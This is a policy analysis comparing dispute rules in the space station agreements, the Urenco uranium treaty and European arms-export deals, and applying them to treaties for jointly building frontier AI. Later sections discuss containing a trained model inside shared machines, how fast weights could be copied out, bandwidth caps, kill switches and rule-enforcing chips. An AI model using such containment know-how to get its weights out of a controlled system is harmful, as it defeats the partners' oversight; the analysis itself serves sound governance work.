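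The space station partners' basic treaty is the Intergovernmental Agreement of January 1998, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints. The working rules are in memoranda that NASA, the American space agency, signed with each of the other partners. The one for Russia is the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, now called Roscosmos.

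### Who decides when consensus fails

Each partner keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. The partners aim for consensus on decisions about running the whole station. Each of the five agencies has a representative on the Multilateral Coordination Board, the highest joint body, and NASA's representative chairs it. If the members can't agree in the time available, the chair may decide alone.

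NASA can overrule all four other partners, but a partner that objects can start formal consultations and need not carry out the decision on its own modules until they end. If NASA imposed a new operating procedure and Russia objected, the procedure would apply everywhere except in the Russian modules during the consultations. The memorandum has a similar rule for design disputes. Russia can appeal to a committee that the two agencies chair jointly, and in the meantime it may delay carrying out the decision on its modules while NASA goes ahead on the American ones.

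However, Article 18.5 of the memorandum keeps decisions in force during a dispute unless the two agencies agree otherwise. The most likely reading is that the decision binds everyone else while the objector's own modules are temporarily exempt, but the text doesn't say so explicitly.

The partners also divide responsibility for safety. NASA works with the others to set minimum requirements for the whole station. Each partner then writes detailed requirements for its own modules, which must be at least as strict, and certifies that the modules meet them. NASA certifies the safety of the whole station and is responsible for it, even though Russia controls and certifies some of the modules.

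In an emergency in orbit, the agencies follow procedures agreed beforehand, or consult each other if no procedure fits. If they have no time to consult or can't agree quickly enough, NASA makes the decisions necessary to protect the station and its crew. This is NASA's strongest formal power, though it still needs the cooperation of the partner whose crew and equipment are involved.

A dispute that the agencies can't settle among themselves moves up in four steps.

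| Step | Who handles it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials chosen by the heads of the agencies | None |
| 2 | The heads of the agencies | None |
| 3 | Governments, with all five partners if one asks for it | Partners must agree to talks "promptly" |
| 4 | An outside mediator or arbitrator, if the partners concerned agree to use one | None |

Either side can refuse the last step, so no outside body can impose a settlement. A partner that remains dissatisfied can leave with a year's notice. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using its equipment, including the station's robotic arm. Russia has no such duty, although the station depends on Russian engines, which keep it in orbit, at least as much as on the Canadian equipment. A Russian threat to leave is therefore much stronger than a Canadian one.

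### The right to judge whether a use is peaceful

The treaty reserves the station for peaceful purposes but does not define "peaceful". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the word rules out all military activity in space or only aggression. The partners avoided settling this by agreeing, in Article 9(3)(b), that the partner that provides a module determines whether a proposed use of it is peaceful.

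The provision lets the partner that provided a module veto uses it judges not to be peaceful, and proceed with uses it judges peaceful even if other partners object. For example, NASA can use 46.7 per cent of the research space in the European laboratory. If it wanted to test a military sensor there, Europe could judge the test not to be peaceful and refuse. NASA could then run the same test in the American laboratory, even if Europe still objected. The board's chair cannot overrule either judgement, because the memorandum provides only for consultation in such disputes. If the talks failed, the judgement of the partner that provided the module would presumably stand.

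The right has several limits:

- A partner cannot use it to stop another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure, such as electricity. American solar panels are the main power source, so without this limit the United States could have blocked a European experiment by calling it military and withholding power.
- It covers the purpose of an experiment but not its safety. Every partner still has to meet the station-wide safety requirements and try to avoid seriously disrupting the others' work.
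- It does not let a partner admit outsiders. If a country outside the partnership, or a company from one, wants to use a research module, all five partners must agree, so each has a veto.

A treaty on shared AI computing could copy the provision. The state that supplied a cluster would decide whether to allow a defence project on it, but could not cut off electricity or network connections that its partners needed for their own clusters. That would be clearer than EuroHPC's Statutes, from which readers must largely infer that a state may admit a user its partners would refuse.

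Article 9(3)(b) would be a poor model for rules on dangerous training runs. A military experiment in the American laboratory may offend European governments, but it doesn't usually endanger anyone in Europe. A model trained on one partner's share of a computer could harm people in all the partner countries. The Station partners left safety out of the article, and the drafters of an AI treaty would have even more reason to leave it out of a similar provision.

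### Dennis Tito's flight in 2001

Russia sold the American businessman Dennis Tito a seat on a Soyuz spacecraft due to fly to the station in April 2001. The spacecraft was also going to replace the ageing Soyuz that served as the station's lifeboat, so the partners could hardly cancel the flight and argued instead about whether Tito should be on it. In March, NASA refused to train Tito at its centre in Houston, and his two Russian crewmates at first refused to train without him.

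The Multilateral Coordination Board (2001) summarised three objections shared by the United States, Europe, Canada and Japan. Tito had not completed the training in the draft guidelines for crews, the resident crew would be too busy to have a visitor on board, and the legal arrangements were not ready. The first objection was weaker than it sounds, because the guidelines were only a draft and the partners had not yet adopted a common standard.

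Russia asked for an exemption on 20 April. The chair passed the request to a panel on crew matters, which decides by consensus. The board met on 23 and 24 April and approved the exemption unanimously, four days before the launch.

In return, Russia and Tito agreed to extra safety training on board, rules on conduct and liability, and limits on his access to the non-Russian modules. NASA reduced the resident crew's schedule to essential work during his visit. The crew panel had until June to produce criteria for every kind of crew member, including paying visitors. The board claimed only that these measures would reduce "some of the added risk".

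Formally, the objectors were in the stronger position. Each had a veto in the crew panel, and NASA could have broken a deadlock on the board. If NASA had ruled against the flight, Russia could have started consultations, but its right to hold back on its own modules did not clearly include a right to fly someone the chair had rejected. But Russia had the rocket, the spacecraft and the modules where Tito would live. NASA could have stopped him only by escalating a dispute with a partner it needed to keep the station running.

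The four partners therefore gave up a veto they would have struggled to enforce and got a common standard in exchange. The criteria, which followed later that year, created a category of "spaceflight participants" and set standards for their health, conduct and training. The next paying visitor, Mark Shuttleworth, flew in April 2002 after some training in Houston.

Partners in an AI project could make the same exchange by approving a contested run on condition that everyone accepts a general rule by a fixed date. The drawback is that the run goes ahead before the rule exists. The board set no penalty for missing its June deadline, which fell weeks after Tito's return.

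### Air leaks in the Russian segment

The dispute over air leaks has lasted much longer. The leaks are in a short tunnel, PrK in its Russian abbreviation, between the Russian module Zvezda and a docking port for cargo ships. NASA (2026) traces the cracks there to 2019. The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* reports that crews had found at least six by the end of 2021 and covered them with sealant and plastic film.

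The leak rates come from NASA and its Inspector General, partly through later reports, including Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*, Starlust's *Russian segment of the International Space Station has begun leaking again* and 24 Канал's *Все дуже погано*.

| Date | Air lost per day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Less than 0.45 kg | Crew and engineers detect the leak |
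| February 2024 | Just over 0.9 kg | NASA reports that the rate has doubled |
| April 2024 | About 1.7 kg | Highest reported rate; NASA later gives the leak its top risk rating |
| January 2026 | None measurable | Pressure is stable after repairs |
| May 2026 | About 0.45 kg | Pressure falls again as the crew unloads a cargo ship |
| First week of June 2026 | About 0.9 kg | Roscosmos plans a more drastic repair |

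The lost air is a minor problem. The station holds very roughly 1,200 kilograms of air, so even the worst leak removed about 0.14 per cent a day, and cargo ships can bring more. The greater danger is that the metal could break. In Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell calls it "unlikely but not impossible" that a small crack could suddenly grow and destroy the station. Roscosmos says the crew is not in danger.

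NASA's Inspector General reported in September 2024 that NASA and Roscosmos had not agreed on the leak rate at which the tunnel would become untenable. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch before the leak reached that point. Part of the difficulty is that leak rate is only a proxy for danger, as training compute is for AI models. A crack could leak slowly for years and then fail, or leak faster without ever failing. Even so, an agreed limit would have given both agencies a point at which to act. Without one, the fallback rule let Roscosmos keep using the tunnel while they argued.

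They also disagreed about the cause. Robert Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, described both positions in November 2024. Russian engineers thought small vibrations had probably fatigued the metal, and did not consider a sudden break-up realistic. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including pressure, mechanical stress and the properties of the metal, and thought a catastrophic failure was possible. According to 24 Канал, Cabana said each side was convinced of its own view but could not prove it to the other's satisfaction.

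The agencies therefore needed a rule on which of them had the burden of proof. The tunnel would have stayed closed if Roscosmos had to prove it safe, and in use if NASA had to prove it dangerous. The station's agreements don't assign this burden for an old module that a partner has already certified. An AI agreement could assign it in advance, for example by stating that once outside testers raise a serious alarm, the partner that wants to continue a run must show that the run is safe.

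### The standoff of June 2026

On Friday 5 June, Roscosmos began preparing to cut a bracket in the tunnel so that cosmonauts could reach a suspected leak. NASA objected that the method could increase the risk to the tunnel's structure, and sent five crew members to shelter in a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule, ready to leave the station.

Both agencies said little afterwards about the disagreement, but Futurism notes that officials anonymously gave the press a harsher account. In that account, Roscosmos had first wanted to use a drill and had not shown NASA why its repair would work. NASA threatened to put its astronauts in the capsule to show its disagreement publicly, but Roscosmos was unmoved. Cosmonauts later approached the bracket with a saw.

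According to Billings (2026), *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*, Roscosmos abandoned the cut and the crew soon returned to normal work. Nobody has established whether the sheltering influenced Roscosmos's decision, but it made a private engineering argument public within hours, which the formal steps would probably not have done.

NASA might have argued that the planned cut created an emergency in which it had the final say. Its public update mentions instructions to the people who sheltered, but no order to Roscosmos to call off the cut. Such an order would have been hard to enforce anyway, because Russian cosmonauts had the saw and were in a Russian module.

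It is still unclear whether Roscosmos will keep using the tunnel. According to The Insider, the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin wrote on Telegram in October, citing unnamed sources, that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into mothballing it. Cargo ships would still dock there to adjust the station's orbit, but the crew would no longer open the hatch to unload them. Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* also reported a permanent closure. The head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied on 29 October that his agency planned to mothball the tunnel.

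The next cargo ship docked at a different Russian module in late November, although it was Zvezda's turn, according to Коммерсантъ's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. That fits the reports of a closure better than it fits the denial, but one docking doesn't prove that the closure is permanent.

### Protection by closing a hatch

The agencies have managed the danger without agreeing on how serious it is. Crews keep the hatch to the tunnel closed most of the time. When they have to open it to reach a cargo ship, they close another hatch to seal off the American segment, so that segment would keep its air if the tunnel failed. NASA needs Russian cooperation to keep the tunnel hatch closed, because it is in the Russian segment. But NASA can seal off its own segment even if Roscosmos thinks the precaution is unnecessary.

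This works because it reduces the risk by the same proportion whoever is right. Let r be the chance that the tunnel fails in a given year and f the share of the time that its hatch is open. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, the chance that it happens while the hatch is open is

r × f.

Suppose, using invented figures, that NASA puts r at 5 per cent and Roscosmos puts it at 0.1 per cent. If the hatch is open 2 per cent of the time, the risk on NASA's estimate falls to 0.1 per cent, the level that Roscosmos accepted. The real benefit may be smaller, because docking and unloading could strain the tunnel at the times when people need to open it. Sealing off the American segment protects it during those hours as well.

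Separation protects the crew better than it protects the station. The partners designed the station to use Russian engines to help stay in orbit and American solar panels for most of its power, so neither half would last long alone. A closed hatch can also cut people off from the spacecraft that would take them home. When the five sheltered in June, NASA put the American astronaut Chris Williams, who had arrived on a Soyuz, in the Dragon with the four people who had come in it.

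### Whether AI computing has a hatch

Partners that share an AI machine can copy part of this design. Each could have its own chips, storage and network connections, and disconnect them when it distrusted another partner's run. How well this would protect it depends on how the harm would spread. The partners could also divide safety rules the same way, with common minimum requirements for anything that could affect the whole machine and stricter requirements for each partner's own section.

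| Danger from another partner's run | Would disconnecting one's own section help? |
|---|---|
| AI agents break into neighbouring files | Yes, if it happens before the break-in |
| The run overloads shared power or cooling | Only if those are separate too |
| Someone copies the finished model to another machine | No |
| The finished model helps criminals attack a hospital | No, because the attack need not pass through the shared machine |

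Most of the immediate danger to the space station's American segment would come through a hatch that NASA can close. The worst dangers from a frontier model, however, would reach a partner's population through the internet or a criminal's laboratory, so the partners would have to prevent them by keeping the model inside the shared computing system. A cautious partner would therefore need control over whether the model can leave another partner's section of that system, and a more risk-tolerant partner has little reason to grant it.

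Partners sharing an AI system would also have to block outgoing connections early, before anyone copies the model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it to another country in about 27 minutes. A station crew can stop air from escaping by closing a hatch, but disconnecting the original machine does not affect a copy that already exists.

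Partners could instead limit how fast data leaves the machine. At 1 megabit a second, the same copy would take about six months, but the connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough to serve many users. Someone could still carry out a disk, however, and whoever ran the machine might be able to remove the limit. The treaty proposals that rely on kill switches and divided keys are meant to solve the second problem by denying any one partner sole control.

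Crews on the station keep the tunnel closed unless they have a reason to open it. Partners in a shared AI machine could treat a new model the same way, sealing it inside the machine before training starts and requiring several partners to approve each copy that leaves. If they couldn't agree, the model would stay there, so a cautious partner would be protected without first having to convince the others of the risk.

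## Disputed exports from jointly run uranium plants and arms programmes

On the space station, each partner can usually apply its own judgement inside its own modules. Partners that make something together for sale can't divide the decision that way, because they must either send a shipment to a distrusted buyer or withhold it. Two European partnerships have faced this problem since the early 1970s. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium together through the company Urenco, and all three governments must approve its exports. France and Germany adopted nearly the opposite rule for the weapons they build together, promising not to block each other's exports except in unusual cases.

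### The Treaty of Almelo

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the variety that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. The same centrifuges can do both, so exporting them could help a country build a weapon. Exporting fuel could too, because used fuel contains plutonium.

The three governments signed their treaty in Almelo, the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the full text. A Joint Committee supervises the partnership. Each government has one representative with one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on all proposals to send equipment, material or technical information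 outside the three countries, and it can give the joint companies binding instructions.

Each government can therefore veto exports. The treaty has no separate rule for deadlocks, but since an export requires a decision, the goods presumably stay where they are until all three governments agree.

The veto doesn't cover orders from customers in the three countries. The companies must fill such an order if the customer's government, or someone in its territory, provides any extra finance the others won't. The Netherlands, for example, could not have used the committee to deny fuel to German power stations.

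Article III forbids any of the three partners to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, so a dissatisfied partner cannot set up on its own. A government can run a new commercial research programme alone only if it has offered the programme to the joint companies and they have not accepted within four months. It must then offer the results to the companies before using the results itself.

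The committee's decisions must all meet a common minimum. The governments must ensure that nothing from the partnership helps a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and this covers West Germany and the Netherlands as well as outside buyers. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even for Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Inspections and accounting by Euratom (the European nuclear agency), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the British government are meant to verify compliance. The partners disagreed about how much assurance a civilian buyer must give, which the minimum doesn't settle.

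Disputes go first to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and finally to three arbitrators, who decide by majority and without appeal. Any government can block arbitration on security grounds, which would not be hard to claim in a dispute over nuclear exports. No partner could give notice to leave during the first ten years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The safeguards continue after a partner leaves, at least until the governments agree on a replacement.

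### The Dutch objection to supplying Brazil

West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, and Urenco contracted to supply fuel for two of them, Angra II and III, from 1981. Brazil was then a military dictatorship that had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dutch government worried most about plutonium, which Brazil could separate from the used fuel through a chemical process called reprocessing.

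A declassified February 1978 issue of the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* describes the dispute as American analysts saw it. The Dutch had pressed for strict rules on storing the plutonium but knew they had little leverage, because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil regardless of Dutch objections. In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted a compromise. Brazil could store plutonium under IAEA rules if such rules existed by 1985, when the first fuel would be due for reprocessing. If they did not, Brazil and the three partners would work out an ad hoc arrangement.

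The Dutch parliament rejected that compromise a few weeks later. It wanted Brazil to accept firmer storage rules by 1981, and any new Urenco customer to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear activities, not just those using Urenco's fuel. But in the same week parliament approved an expansion of the Almelo plant, which Britain and West Germany badly wanted, and so gave up what was probably the best leverage the Dutch had.

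The parliament had reasons to give it up. British and West German officials had applied strong pressure, and according to the CIA they could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had refused the expansion. The approval disappointed some West German businessmen, who wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil on their own if the Dutch kept resisting, even if this destroyed the consortium. This was a forecast, not a recorded threat, but such a threat would have been credible. The treaty gave the Dutch a veto over exports from all the joint plants, but they could physically hold back only what was in the Netherlands, and Urenco also enriched uranium at Capenhurst in England.

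Britain also had a veto. When asked in March whether he would use it, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament there was "no need for a veto" because the agreed safeguards were adequate, according to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record. Britain and the Netherlands had accepted the same treaty and were considering the same terms, so they differed over how much assurance was enough. In May another minister said talks with the Dutch, West German and Brazilian governments were continuing, according to Hansard.

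The Dutch lower house gave way in mid-1978 and narrowly approved the supply to Brazil, according to the history website Kernenergie in Nederland. The parties in favour held 81 of the 150 seats. Several Christian Democrats had criticised the deal for months or years, but their whole parliamentary group voted for it when defeat threatened to cause a cabinet crisis. Work on the site for the Almelo expansion had already begun on 16 May.

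### What the Dutch obtained

*Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978), published in Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, reproduces the notes that the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged in Brasília on 1 September 1978. Brazil promised not to use the enriched uranium, or any nuclear material later produced from it, for explosives. It could re-export the material only with West Germany's consent. The Netherlands, the partner with the most doubts, would receive only copies of Brazil's notifications.

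On plutonium, the notes closely resemble the compromise that the Dutch parliament had rejected. All four governments would work towards an IAEA storage scheme. If it looked unlikely to be ready in time, they would agree on a temporary one. The notes contain no 1981 deadline, and they don't cover full-scope safeguards for new customers.

The Dutch ambassador also stated how his government understood the deal. If no IAEA scheme existed at least two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would start work on a scheme of their own, and one of the two would be ready before any reprocessing. He said the partners shared this understanding and assumed Brazil did too.

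The statement was an improvement, but Brazil, the buyer, was one of the four governments that had to agree on the temporary scheme, so it could veto the rules for its own plutonium. If Brazil had refused every proposal, the Dutch could have argued that reprocessing had to wait, but this isn't explicit in the notes. A safer fallback rule would have barred reprocessing until a scheme was in force.

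The governments never had to find out, because Angra II didn't start up until 2000 and Brazil never built the commercial reprocessing plant it had planned. The IAEA scheme was never set up either. The parliament's other demand, for full-scope safeguards, looks better in hindsight. In 1987 Brazil announced that it had learned to enrich uranium in a secret programme outside international inspection, the kind of programme those safeguards are meant to cover.

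### Weapons with parts from two countries

A uranium partnership can decide on exports in one committee. But when two countries build a weapon together, each normally applies its own export law to the parts made on its territory, so either can stop the finished product. France and West Germany tried to prevent this with an agreement concluded on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972. B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019) says the agreement is named after the two defence ministers, Helmut Schmidt and Michel Debré.

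Under the agreement, each country could oppose the other's exports from joint projects only in exceptional circumstances. *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021), a study for the Brussels research institute GRIP, identifies two weaknesses: the agreement covered only the seven joint projects then under way, and nobody had made clear which circumstances were exceptional.

Many later disputes fell outside it. According to Géhin and Quéau, Germany prevented France from exporting armoured vehicles to two countries, including Saudi Arabia, in 2012 and 2014 by stopping German subcontractors from supplying parts. A small French company also reportedly lost half its jobs when Germany blocked a sale to Saudi Arabia of heavy towing vehicles that the company was to make for Germany's Rheinmetall.

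France and Germany must both judge arms exports by the same eight EU criteria, which include the buyer's human rights record and the risk to regional peace. But no EU court enforces the criteria, and each government interprets them for itself. In 2018, France issued 159 arms export licences for Saudi Arabia and Germany issued 15, though Germany issued about twice as many licences as France worldwide over five years. Licence counts are a crude measure, partly because companies pursue different customers, but the governments plainly disagreed about Saudi Arabia. Late in 2018, Germany stopped issuing new licences for the country, citing the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen. French ministers replied that the weapons France had licensed since 2015 were defending Saudi territory, and that there was no evidence of deliberate Saudi attacks on civilians.

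### The agreement of 2019 and its successor

France and Germany announced a new deal on arms exports in Toulouse on 16 October 2019 and exchanged formal letters a week later. The old arrangement had failed to prevent vetoes. French officials told the news agency AFP that either country could previously halt the export of jointly made weapons, Business Standard reported.

Spain joined through a wider agreement of 17 September 2021. Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, which lists no other parties. The UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) has the text in English. A partner's power to object depends on how the product came about.

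| Product | When a partner may object | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint government programme | Only if the sale compromises its direct interests or national security | Partners hear of a possible sale well before formal negotiations. An objector has two months to give notice, and high-level talks follow at once |
| Joint project between companies that the governments have recognised | Same | Same two months and talks |
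| Other systems with less than 20 per cent of their value from the partner | Same | The partner issues its permits "without delay" |
| Other systems with more than 20 per cent from the partner | Whenever its own export law allows | Its ordinary licensing procedure |

The 20 per cent threshold therefore doesn't apply to the largest joint projects, such as a fighter jet that governments commission together. Even a partner that builds half of such a jet has promised not to object to its export without a serious reason. Military Periscope's *Deal Reached With Berlin On Arms Exports* (2019) cites diplomats who described the deal as a German veto above 20 per cent, but that is correct only for the last row of the table.

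Only the objecting government judges whether its reason is serious enough. The agreement doesn't define "direct interests", and it provides for talks but no arbitrator. For joint government programmes, an objector must at least try to propose alternatives. The agreement doesn't say what happens if talks fail, and it doesn't treat two months of silence as consent. The objector can keep withholding a permit for its own parts, so delay may still favour the objector even though the agreement's principle favours the exporter.

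Britain described the agreement as creating an "expectation" that partners will look favourably on joint exports, and said it would keep judging every application by its own criteria (UK government (2025)). Any partner can leave with six months' notice, but the agreement still applies to licences that companies requested before that partner left.

### An export just below and just above the threshold

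In an invented example, a French company sells 100 armoured vehicles for €500 million, plus €100 million of spare parts and training. The vehicles aren't part of any joint programme. The agreement leaves spare parts and training out of the total, so the German share is calculated as a percentage of €500 million, and the threshold for that share is €100 million.

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
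|---|---|---|
| German engines and gearboxes bought directly | €95 million | €95 million |
| German parts inside a French cooling system | None | €10 million |
| German share | 19% | 21% |
| Who assesses the buyer | France alone | France and Germany |
| Can Germany refuse over human rights? | Not on that ground alone, unless its direct interests or security are at stake | Yes, if German law allows |

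The French manufacturer has to count the parts inside the cooling system if the system's supplier provides more than 2 per cent of the vehicles' total value. If the system costs €30 million, its supplier provides 6 per cent, so the manufacturer has to count them. The buyer and the vehicle are almost the same in both cases, but Germany has an ordinary right to refuse the export only in the €30 million case.

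The manufacturer can get back below the threshold by replacing €6 million of German parts with French ones, which cuts the German share to 19.8 per cent. It could also add French electronics that raise the total value above €525 million, so that the €105 million of German parts makes up less than 20 per cent. The rule thus gives companies a reason to buy less from the stricter country, though a weaker one than if any German part could stop a sale.

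Each country's share is counted separately. A French vehicle could contain 15 per cent each from Germany, Spain and Britain, and none of the three could apply its ordinary rules, although together they supplied nearly half the vehicle. The governments also worded the threshold inconsistently. Article 3 requires a share "below" the agreed percentage, while an annex covers any share that "does not exceed" 20 per cent. British officials have used both versions, one in *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026) and the other in an open licence announced in *NTE 2026/19* (2026).

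The partners excluded sensitive products such as guns, ammunition, missiles, bombs, tank turrets and aircraft engines from the 20 per cent rule. A German supplier of missile parts therefore can't rely on the rule, however small the value of its contribution.

### The German block on Eurofighter sales

Germany builds the Eurofighter Typhoon with Britain, Italy and Spain, and makes the centre section of its fuselage. Britain usually leads sales to the Middle East. It signed a preliminary agreement with Saudi Arabia in March 2018 for 48 more aircraft, but Germany stopped granting export licences for Saudi Arabia later that year, which prevented the sale.

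The halt also affected Meteor, an air-to-air missile that the European company MBDA makes for the Eurofighter. Géhin and Quéau recount that Germany had blocked its export to Saudi Arabia by February 2019. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wrote to his German counterpart that he was very worried about the effect on British and European industry. The French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that joint weapons programmes made no sense if export bans could stop the sales. Some manufacturers began to talk about designing "German-free" weapons.

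Germany opposed the sale of new Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for more than five years. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still saying that no decision would come soon. On 7 January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced that Germany would no longer block the sale. She pointed out that Saudi Arabia had been shooting down missiles fired at Israel by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

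The dispute over Turkey was shorter. In November 2023 its defence minister said that Turkey wanted 40 Eurofighters and that Britain and Spain supported the sale and were trying to persuade Germany. In April 2025 the German press reported that the outgoing government had blocked the sale after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. The next government, under Friedrich Merz, approved the export on 23 July 2025, the day Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement. Turkey ordered 20 aircraft on 27 October for up to £8 billion.

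In both cases, a German government changed its mind about the buyer, and no board or court overruled Germany. In the Saudi case, the change came after the Gaza war had altered the government's view of its own interests. Neither dispute tests the newer export agreement, because Britain joined it only after Germany had lifted both blocks.

The agreement might make a future German refusal harder to defend. The murder of a journalist in Istanbul or the arrest of a mayor is a serious human rights concern, but neither clearly compromises Germany's direct interests or national security. But Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, has not joined the agreement, and Britain still could not force Germany to supply the fuselage.

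### Formal vetoes and replaceable partners

The Dutch parliament gave way on uranium exports to Brazil within months, while Germany held out against arms exports to Saudi Arabia for years. This happened even though the Dutch had the stronger formal position. Urenco needed their vote for every export, whereas Germany had promised France since the 1970s not to block joint exports without exceptional cause. The main reason was probably that Britain could enrich uranium in England but couldn't finish a Eurofighter without its German fuselage section. The Dutch were in much the same position as OpenAI during Microsoft's Bing test in India, because their partner could proceed without them.

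Because decisions required unanimity, the other partners had to keep negotiating with the Dutch, and Brazil accepted conditions on storage that it might otherwise have avoided. The partnership also survived, and the Dutch were still members when Urenco's Gronau plant opened in 1985. But the Netherlands approved a sale on terms its own parliament had found too weak, so its formal veto didn't preserve its standards.

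Germany's blocks on exports preserved more of its standards while they lasted, but made its partners less willing to develop weapons with it. Mediapart's *France and Germany agree new rules* reports that Germany's effective veto had hindered the development of new tanks, combat jets and drones. The 2019 agreement was meant to restore confidence, partly by having Germany give up control over exports of systems below the threshold. France alone now assesses whether those sales respect the commitments both countries have made.

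Géhin and Quéau call the result an agreement to disagree, and regret that the two governments did not adopt a joint certificate for buyers or place officials in each other's licensing offices. They also see some pressure on France to avoid the most provocative sales, since an embarrassed Germany might withdraw. That pressure is weak, because Germany would also lose the agreement's benefits if it withdrew.

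Under unanimity, every new partner adds a veto. Under the 20 per cent rule, at most four countries can each supply more than the threshold, because five such shares would total more than 100 per cent. One of the four would normally be the exporter. A large group would find this rule easier to work with, but its smaller members would have little protection.

### Handing over a jointly trained model

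Suppose several countries have trained a frontier model on shared machines and one of them wants to let a foreign government use it. A rule based on contributions would fit this case badly, because a country's share of the cost does not indicate its share of the risk. In the arms trade, a country that makes 5 per cent of a vehicle arguably bears little responsibility for how the buyer uses it, and the vehicle usually poses no danger to that country's own population. But a country that supplied 5 per cent of the computing for a model could suffer as much as the others if the buyer used the model for cyberattacks.

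The national security exception would also be harder to keep narrow for AI models. Few exports of armoured vehicles threaten Germany directly, but almost any transfer of a model with dangerous cyber or biological abilities could plausibly threaten every partner. Partners that promised to object only on security grounds would therefore each keep nearly a full veto, unless they agreed beforehand which test results would justify an objection.

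Partners would also have less time to use their leverage. A fighter jet needs spare parts for decades and a reactor needs new fuel regularly, so a supplier that regrets a sale can still withhold the next delivery. A buyer with a copy of a model's weights needs nothing more from the partners, except perhaps an export licence for the chips to run it on. If the buyer has only remote access, whoever runs the model can still cut it off, much as a supplier can withhold reactor fuel.

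That suggests using both rules. Handing over the weights could require unanimity, as at Urenco, because the partners can't reverse it. Remote access could go ahead unless a partner gave a serious reason against it. The deadline would be days instead of two months, and service would stop while the partners discussed an objection. A permissive partner could still sell the service to most customers, so it might be more willing to accept a veto over the weights.

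The conditions in the Brazilian notes also applied to all later generations of nuclear material made from the exported uranium. An AI agreement could similarly cover any model that a buyer derives from the original, whether by training it further or by using its answers to train a new one. This would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by weighing and measuring what remains, whereas copying a model's files leaves the originals intact.

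Urenco's export rules also failed to stop the partnership's most damaging leak. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. No government had proposed that export, so the Joint Committee had nothing to veto. Khan still needed to get thousands of centrifuges built from the designs, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished model.

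## Proposed treaties for building frontier AI jointly

The Urenco and space station agreements cover other technologies, but several researchers have drafted agreements for frontier AI. No government has adopted any of these drafts, though some are detailed enough for a reader to work out who would win a dispute.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and its allies build AGI in one jointly owned project, "Intelsat for AGI". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to large training runs. This David Abecassis is a different person from the Abecassis who co-wrote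 the 2025 blueprint for pooling computing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would enforce whatever rules the participating states had signed.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft | Rule-enforcing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a large run | The United States alone, inside the project | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some exceptions; just below that, American and Chinese inspectors must both agree | Anyone whose run fits the rules on the chips |
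| Who can stop one | The United States by vote, or a founder with a kill switch | A technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes its order | About half the approving states, by refusing to renew the rules |
| Who can change the rules | The United States, with enough other members | The United States and China together | All approving states, or k of n in a variant |
| What applies without agreement | Finished models stay undeployed, but training can continue | The existing limits | The old rules if a majority renews them; otherwise the chips lock |

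### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* presents it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic value, and that the United States and its allies gained more than the United States would have alone.

MacAskill's proposal has nine founding countries. Five are the English-speaking intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the chip industry depends on the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead of any competitor that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

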